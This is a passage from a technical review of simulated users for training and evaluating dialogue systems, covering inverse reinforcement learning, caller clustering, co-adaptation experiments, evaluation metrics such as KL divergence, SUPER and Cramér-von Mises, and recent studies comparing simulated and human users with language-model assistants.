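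Inverse reinforcement learning usually assumes that the demonstrator acts optimally, as *Relative Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2011) notes, but people make mistakes. Under this assumption, a caller who doesn't notice that the system misheard the price range will seem not to care about the price. *Score-based Inverse Reinforcement Learning* relaxes the assumption by learning a reward from dialogues that each have an overall score, so a failed conversation need not count as an example to follow. This reward may better describe what people want, but a simulated user that maximizes it perfectly will make fewer mistakes than people do.

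A partial remedy, which the group used in its later work on co-adaptation, is to choose actions at random with probabilities that depend on their Q-values:

λᵢ = exp(Q(s, aᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(Q(s, aⱼ)/τ)

The simulated user almost always picks the best action when τ is low, and its choices become more random as τ rises. The worse a mistake is, the less often the simulated user makes it. Human errors don't necessarily follow that pattern, since a confusing question can lead many callers to make the same serious mistake.

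### Different kinds of caller

Pooled recordings cause the same problem for simulators as for policies, because they mix experienced callers, who state everything at once, with newcomers, who wait for instructions. In the clustering paper, Pietquin and his colleagues therefore tried to separate these groups before building a simulator. For each dialogue, they added up the discounted features φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + …, which gives a vector of the same size however long the dialogue was. They then used the K-means algorithm, which does not need the reward, to sort the vectors into K groups around K centres.

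They first tested this on 3,000 artificial dialogues, 1,544 with an "expert" and 1,456 with a "novice". There were 14 system acts, 27 combinations of slot status and 10 user acts, so each dialogue became a list of 3,780 numbers. K-means split the dialogues into groups of 1,549 and 1,451, whose user-act frequencies resembled those of the two artificial users.

The matching group sizes are weaker evidence of accuracy than they seem, because errors in the two directions nearly cancel out. The two users differed only in how often they responded to the greeting by giving all the values, which the expert did 90% of the time and the novice 10%. Otherwise both stayed silent. Since a silent expert looks the same as a silent novice, even a perfect method would misplace about 300 dialogues.

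The other test used 480 dialogues between people and a hand-written 12-slot system. The user's state now included whether the person was annoyed and whether the system had understood correctly. More than four groups brought little improvement, so the researchers used four, with 35, 124, 114 and 207 dialogues. The average cosine similarity between a dialogue and the centre of its group, which is 1 for vectors pointing in the same direction, rose from 0.4 when the whole corpus was treated as one group to between 0.55 and 0.70 within the four groups.

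Grouping similar dialogues will raise this figure whether or not distinct types of caller exist. As further evidence, the researchers compared how often each group used each dialogue act. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions, was between 1.99 and 2.52 when they compared one group with each of the other three. They did not report how much those three differed from one another, and they had not yet worked out how the groups differed.

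*Behavior Specific User Simulation in Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2012) uses inverse reinforcement learning to build a separate simulated user for each behaviour in a corpus. The experiments supported the method. A designer can then check a policy against several kinds of caller, but dividing the corpus leaves less data for each simulated user, and a group of 35 dialogues is a small basis for inferring preferences.

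### Users and systems that adapt to each other

People adapt to each other in conversation, for example by defining an abbreviation once and using it from then on. In *Co-adaptation in Spoken Dialogue Systems*, a chapter in *Natural Interaction with Robots, Knowbots and Smartphones* (Mariani, Rosset and colleagues, 2014), Chandramohan, Geist, Fabrice Lefèvre and Pietquin tried to reproduce this mutual adaptation. They doubted that online learning with real callers would achieve it. While the system is becoming more flexible, callers may be learning to say only what it asks for, and these changes can work against each other.

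Their alternative was to let a system and a simulated user take turns at learning. The task had two slots, price range and location. Both sides received the same reward, 20 for each correct slot and 60 for completing the task, with a discount factor of 0.95. Both learned with least-squares policy iteration. The experiment went through four steps:

1. The user learned to talk to a hand-written system that asked for one slot, confirmed it, and then did the same for the other.
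2. The system learned from this user and arrived at the same dialogue, which took five exchanges including the closing.
3. The user learned again while the system sometimes chose other actions, using the random rule above. When the system made its usual choices, the dialogue looked unchanged.
4. The system learned again. It now asked for both slots at once, confirmed both and closed, which took three exchanges.

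The researchers attribute the change in step 4 to what the user had learned in step 3, although no ordinary dialogue showed that learning at the time. If the full reward of 100 arrives at the closing, shortening the dialogue raises the reward's discounted value from about 81 to 90. The hand-written policies that supplied the initial data had never produced such a dialogue. When the researchers added a 40% chance of a recognition error whenever the user gave both values together, the user and the system kept to one slot at a time.

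The result shows that alternating learning can find a better way of talking than the one in the data. It does not show whether people would find the same one, because the experiment involved no human users and the researchers had set the rewards by hand. The experiment therefore did not infer rewards from a corpus, a step on which the argument for realistic adaptation depends. The researchers acknowledged that inferring the rewards first would have been more appropriate, and said that they had chosen a smaller problem for simplicity.

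Sharing one reward also makes the user and the system fully cooperative, but their interests can conflict, as when a caller wants a cheap ticket and the company wants to sell an expensive one. *Human-Machine Dialogue as a Stochastic Game* (Barlier, Perolat and colleagues, including Pietquin, 2015) gave the user and the system separate preferences and trained them jointly on tasks in which they had to reach an agreement. The system learns its best strategy against the best possible user, and in simulation it learned non-trivial strategies.

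This comes close to a question at the end of Pietquin's position paper, which asks whether a designer who knows the user's reward could compute the best dialogue strategy directly, without simulating conversations. In principle this is possible if callers pursue their reward as well as the game assumes. For callers who forget, misunderstand or give up, the designer still needs a model of how they behave.

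## How can one tell whether a simulated user is any good?

A policy can score well with one simulated user and badly with another. Schatzmann, Stuttle and colleagues (2005) showed this in *Effects of the User Model on Simulation-Based Learning of Dialogue Strategies*, using three simulated users trained on the same 697 COMMUNICATOR dialogues. The bigram user chooses its reply based only on the system's last dialogue act. The Levin user, named after Esther Levin, gives only replies that fit the system's last act. If the system asks for the departure city, one probability determines whether the user provides it, and others determine how many more slots the user fills in the same turn. The Pietquin user, from Pietquin's 2004 doctoral thesis, adds a goal, a memory and a rough measure of satisfaction.

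The researchers trained a policy with each simulated user to book a one-way flight, a task with four slots. They gave each test dialogue 25 points for every slot filled and another 25 once it was confirmed, and subtracted one point for each system action.

The bigram policy averaged 129.9 with the bigram user, 20% more than the best hand-written system in the corpus, which scored 108.2. With the Pietquin user, the same policy averaged only 62.9. The policies trained on the Levin and Pietquin users, however, did about as well with the bigram user as the bigram policy did.

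The bigram policy failed because it relied on a quirk of the bigram user. That user was trained on turns in which the system confirmed a slot in passing and the caller said something, so it also replied when the system only confirmed a slot in passing. The Pietquin user usually stays silent in that situation, especially if the value is right, so the policy tried to confirm the same slots for several turns and lost a point each time.

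Swapping one simulated user for another cannot expose a flaw that they all share. All three policies opened by asking for all four slots at once, whereas the hand-written systems asked for only 24% to 43% of the unknown slots in a given state. People are unlikely to answer four questions at once, and the recogniser would make more mistakes if they did, but none of the simulated users reflected this.

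Schatzmann and colleagues therefore also tried a check that needs no simulated user. For 643 recorded dialogues, they measured how closely the system's actions agreed with each learned policy and whether closer agreement went with a higher score. The correlation was 0.28 for the Pietquin policy, 0.21 for the Levin policy and 0.16 for the bigram policy. They dismissed the 0.16 as not significant, but they used a threshold of 0.195, which is the usual one for about 100 dialogues. For 643 dialogues the threshold is about 0.08, which 0.16 exceeds. The order of the three policies is encouraging, but even a correlation of 0.28 accounts for only 8% of the variation in scores, and no system in the recordings behaved like the learned policies.

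### Eight criteria

Pietquin and Hastie (2012), in *A survey on metrics for the evaluation of user simulations*, compared thirteen kinds of metric. Helen Hastie worked at Heriot-Watt University in Edinburgh, another partner in the CLASSiC project. They wanted a metric to meet eight criteria:

1. Consistency: it measures how well the simulated dialogue acts match the statistics of the data.
2. Consistent sequences: it measures whether the acts follow one another as they do in real dialogues.
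3. Quality of learnt strategy: it reflects how good a policy becomes by training on the simulated user.
4. Performance prediction: it indicates how well the simulated user predicts a system's performance with real people.
5. Generalisation: it measures the ability to produce dialogues that are not in the data.
6. Ranking and optimisation: it gives a single number.
7. Task independence: it works for any task and any dialogue system.
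8. Automatic computation: it needs no human judges.

Consistency and generalisation conflict, since a simulated user that replays the recordings is perfectly consistent but does not generalise at all. Pietquin and Hastie also thought a good metric should agree with human judgement, but they left this off the list because it is hard to predict.

They divided the metrics into turn-level ones, which compare single replies or count dialogue acts, and dialogue-level ones, which use properties of whole conversations.

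### Comparing turns

Precision and recall measure how well the simulated user predicts what a real caller says. Schatzmann, Georgila and Young (2005), in *Quantitative Evaluation of User Simulation Techniques for Spoken Dialogue Systems*, brought them into dialogue research from the wider field of user modelling. They gave the simulated user each system turn from a set of held-out dialogues, along with the history and the caller's goal, and compared its reply with the caller's.

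P = 100 × correctly predicted acts / all acts in the simulated reply

R = 100 × correctly predicted acts / all acts in the real reply

The F-measure combines the two into one number:

F = 2PR / (P + R)

If the caller gave a location and a cuisine and the simulated user gives only the cuisine, precision is 100%, recall is 50% and the F-score is about 67%.

These measures count any reply that the caller did not give as an error, however sensible it is. They can also give a higher score to the less realistic of two simulated users. Suppose that 60% of callers answer a question with the location and 40% with the cuisine. A simulated user that always gives the location matches the caller 60% of the time, while one that reproduces the real mixture matches only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²).

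The Kullback-Leibler divergence avoids this problem by comparing overall frequencies. If pᵢ is the frequency of dialogue act i in the real dialogues and qᵢ its frequency in the simulated ones, then

D(P‖Q) = Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ)

Swapping P and Q changes the result, so researchers often average the two directions to get a symmetric dissimilarity:

DS = (D(P‖Q) + D(Q‖P)) / 2

The dissimilarity ignores order, so a simulated user that says goodbye first and names the cuisine last can still score a perfect 0. The measure also has no upper limit, and it needs reliable frequencies, which a small corpus may not provide.

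### Comparing whole dialogues

The simplest dialogue-level metrics compare how often and how quickly people and simulated users complete the task. These metrics are easy to satisfy, by chance or on purpose. As Schatzmann, Georgila and Young pointed out, a simulated user could match the average length of human dialogues exactly by always hanging up after that many turns.

Perplexity takes order into account. It uses the probability p(xᵢ) that the simulated user's model assigns to each of N real dialogues left out of training:

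PP = 2^(−(1/N) Σᵢ log₂ p(xᵢ))

Lower perplexity is better. If the model gives every dialogue a probability of 1/1,000, the perplexity is 1,000, as if it were choosing among 1,000 equally likely dialogues. Perplexity does not measure whether the unrecorded dialogues to which the model also assigns a high probability make sense, or how its simulated users would behave with a different system.

SUPER, the Simulated User Pragmatic Error Rate, comes from Verena Rieser and Oliver Lemon. For each context, it compares the probability of each user act in the real data with its probability in the simulation and awards points:

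| Comparison | Points |
|---|---|
| Only the simulated user performs the act | −1 |
| Only real users perform the act | −1 |
| The probabilities differ by less than ε | +1 |
| They differ by at least ε but less than δ | 0 |
| They differ by δ or more | Minus the difference |

An act can earn points from more than one row. The score is the average over all acts and contexts, and designers choose the limits ε and δ. Rieser and Lemon wanted to reward variety as well as realism. But an exact copy of the recorded frequencies earns the maximum for every act, and a sensible act that no caller used loses a point, so Pietquin and Hastie's conclusion that SUPER measures generalisation is doubtful. SUPER also does not predict how a dialogue system will perform.

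Jason Williams proposed a metric in 2008 that does address performance. Each dialogue receives a score, such as the reward used in training. F₀(x) is the share of real dialogues that score below x, with ties counting half, and F₁(x) is the same share for simulated dialogues. The normalised Cramér-von Mises divergence adds up the squared differences at the N₀ real scores:

D = α √(Σᵢ (F₀(xᵢ) − F₁(xᵢ))²), where α = √(12N₀ / (4N₀² − 1))

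The factor α keeps the result between 0 and 1. Suppose 60% of real dialogues and 80% of simulated dialogues score 75, and the rest score −25. F₀ and F₁ then differ by 0.1 at both scores, and the divergence is about 0.17.

If real people and simulated users both succeeded 60% of the time, the divergence would be 0 even if the people failed because they hung up and the simulated users failed because of recognition errors. It is also hard in practice to test whether a simulated user predicts the scores of a new policy, because real people have to use that policy, and researchers build simulated users largely to avoid such trials.

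Other metrics also compare whole dialogues. Some researchers train a hidden Markov model, or a model of short sequences called N-grams, on the real dialogues and another on the simulated ones, then measure how much the two models diverge. Discourse-BLEU, adapted from machine translation, counts matching sequences of intentions. Human judges can also rate the dialogues, but this is expensive.

Hua Ai and Diane Litman instead measured how well a policy performs after training on each simulated user. *D3.5 Metrics for the evaluation of user simulations* (Pietquin and Hastie, 2010), an earlier version of the survey, mentions a puzzling result from Ai and Litman's work, in which a completely random simulated user did quite well. This may be because random replies expose the policy to more situations. If so, a simulated user can be good for training without being realistic.

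### Six users and three rankings

Rossignol and colleagues' six Bayesian-network users show how much the choice of metric matters. The F-measures below are calculated from the precision and recall the researchers reported. The three users trained with expectation-maximisation are labelled "hidden knowledge".

| Simulated user | F-measure | Dissimilarity | Average turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-coded | 57.9 | 0.880 | 5.283 |
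| Estimated knowledge, no expert | 51.9 | 0.729 | 18.19 |
| Estimated knowledge, with expert | 55.2 | 0.671 | 15.15 |
| Hidden knowledge, little expert weight | 62.8 | 0.667 | 7.690 |
| Hidden knowledge, moderate expert weight | 64.2 | 0.786 | 7.980 |
| Hidden knowledge, heavy expert weight | 68.2 | 0.529 | 8.703 |
| Real dialogues | | | 8.185 |

The simulated user with heavy expert weight has the best F-measure and the lowest dissimilarity. The one with moderate weight ranks second on F-measure and fifth on dissimilarity, yet it comes closest to the real number of turns. On dissimilarity, it ranks below even the user trained on estimated knowledge with an expert's help, whose dialogues last almost twice as long as real ones.

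Some of these differences may be due to chance. The three users with hidden knowledge are all within about half a turn of the real average, and Rossignol and colleagues did not report how much dialogue length varied. They also compared the simulated dialogues with the database used for training, so none of the scores measures generalisation.

### No metric meets every criterion

Pietquin and Hastie concluded that no existing metric had all the desired features, but that the Cramér-von Mises divergence and SUPER had most of them. In their comparison table, each meets six of the eight criteria. Neither measures the quality of the learnt strategy, the divergence ignores sequences, and SUPER does not predict performance. The similarity between hidden Markov models also meets six, although they do not single it out in their conclusion.

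The count depends partly on what one means by generalisation, and Pietquin and Hastie contradict themselves about which metrics measure it. In the text they say that perplexity and the N-gram divergence do and that the Cramér-von Mises divergence does not, but in the table they give the opposite answer for all three. In their 2010 report they had written that generalisation is very difficult to measure with perplexity. Held-out dialogues test a model on new conversations, but only with the same system.

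The text is more convincing than the table on the Cramér-von Mises divergence. An unfamiliar dialogue doesn't worsen the divergence if its score is similar to those of real dialogues, but that doesn't mean the divergence measures whether new behaviour is plausible. If the table were corrected to match the text, the divergence would meet five criteria.

### Scoring users by their own reward

Pietquin and Hastie also proposed their own metric, based on inverse reinforcement learning. They assumed that callers unconsciously try to maximise their satisfaction. The metric would be how much reward a simulated user obtains, using a reward function inferred from real callers' behaviour. A simulated user that obtains little is probably not behaving like a real one.

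Unlike precision or recall, this metric would not penalise a dialogue just for being new. It would also still be usable when the dialogue policy changes. Pietquin and Hastie expected it to meet every criterion except the one about sequences.

They did not test the metric in the survey, and they wrote in their 2010 report that nobody had yet implemented it or tried it on real dialogue data. They also acknowledged that callers want different things and make mistakes. Mistakes are a serious problem for the metric, because a simulated user that never makes any could earn more reward than any person and get the highest score despite being unrealistic. Comparing the simulated user's distribution of rewards with that of real callers would help, but that again requires recordings of people using the system in question.

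The claim of task independence also needs qualifying, because although the method can be applied to any task, the reward it infers is specific to one. For example, a reward for having one's cuisine and price range confirmed is no use for judging a simulated student.

### Later tests with real people

In 2018 Florian Kreyssig and colleagues at Cambridge repeated the cross-model test with a neural simulated user trained on a corpus. Policies trained with it outperformed those trained with a hand-written simulated user, both when the researchers tested each policy on the other simulated user and when real people used the systems.

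In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment with language models. They trained copies of the same small assistant and varied only the simulated user. One was a language model instructed to play a user. Another was the same model after further training on messages people had written to chatbots. Then 283 people each worked on a writing task with two assistants side by side and chose the better reply over at least five turns.

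People preferred the assistant trained with the role-playing user to the untrained assistant in 50.6% of comparisons, so they noticed no improvement from the training. The assistant trained with the user based on human messages won 58.1%. Tests with simulated users had shown the same asymmetry as in 2005. The two trained assistants scored almost the same with the role-playing user, 88.5 and 88.7 out of 100, but 72.9 and 82.5 with the user based on human messages.

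This is direct evidence of the learnt strategy's quality, which most metrics in the 2012 survey fail to provide. Suh and colleagues acknowledge that it is expensive to obtain, and the human trial covered only writing. *MIMESIS* (2026) reports a cheaper test, in which agents trained with a purpose-built simulated user did better than agents trained with GPT-5.5 when tested with nine other simulated users. But nine simulated users can all have the same flaw, as the three in 2005 did.

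In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested how well simulated users predict an AI agent's performance with people. They used τ-bench, a test in which a simulated customer asks the agent to change a flight or return an order. They had 451 people play the customer in 165 tasks and compared them with 31 language models playing the same role. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated customers.

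The simulated customers were too easy to deal with. GPT-4o, playing the customer, was polite in 49.0% of its turns, compared with 15.3% for people, and only 1.0% of its turns were short, compared with 29.0% for people. τ-bench contributes to the problem. As *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) observes, the benchmark's simulated customer ends the conversation only when it has achieved its goal, so it can never decide against that goal.

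Zhou and colleagues also combined behaviour, task success and ratings into an index from 0 to 100, which covers consistency, performance prediction and ranking. The best language model scored 76.0, while different groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. UserLM-8B, which was trained on messages to chatbots, much as the successful simulated user in Suh's experiment was, scored 62.0. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to difficulty in following complex role-playing instructions. A simulated user that is good for training a writing assistant may therefore be a poor choice for playing a customer who wants to return a specific order.

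Their results also show a weakness in any metric that compares scores, including the Cramér-von Mises divergence. People thought 70.6% of the conversations that τ-bench had scored as failures were successful. If the scores are wrong, a simulated user can match their distribution without predicting what people would think of the system.

Overall success rates can hide further errors. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria for 18 of τ-bench's retail tasks. They grouped the tasks by how often the agent had succeeded with simulated customers, then compared simulated and human success rates within each group. For American participants, the rates differed by 15.1 percentage points on average. The agent succeeded only 39.0% of the time with people on tasks that had a 60% success rate in simulation,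 and 30.8% of the time on tasks that had always failed in simulation. Part of the second gap is probably a selection effect, because some tasks will fail all five simulated attempts by bad luck.

The predictions were also less accurate for speakers of African American Vernacular English (an average difference of 20.3 points) than for speakers of Standard American English (11.7 points). A single simulated user would therefore mislead designers more about some callers than others.

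Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *SimulatorArena*, obtained a more favourable result with a less demanding test. They collected 909 conversations in which people used nine language models as assistants for mathematics tutoring or writing, and tested whether ratings from simulated conversations ranked the assistants similarly to human ratings. Giving the simulated user a profile of a real participant raised the rank correlation from 0.61 to 0.77 for tutoring and from 0.55 to 0.70 for writing. This addresses consistency and a limited form of performance prediction, since simulated users can rank assistants correctly even if they make all of them look better than they are. However, the researchers extracted each profile from the same human conversation that the simulated user was meant to reproduce, so the simulated user had information that would not exist for a new user.

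Pietquin wanted a reward-based user mainly so that its behaviour would change when the system changed. None of these results settles whether simulated users do this. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) tests a small part of the question, namely whether users object more when an assistant challenges an opinion they have stated than when it endorses it. The study compares real and simulated replies at the same point in a conversation. One GPT-based simulated user adjusted far less than real people did and tended to repeat its request instead. Another GPT-based user and two based on Claude came closer to real people's behaviour.

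Comparing overall frequencies would miss this failure. Suppose people object 30% of the time after a challenge and 10% after an endorsement, while a simulated user objects 20% of the time after either. If challenges and endorsements are equally common, people and the simulated user both object in 20% of turns overall, and the Kullback-Leibler dissimilarity for objections is 0.
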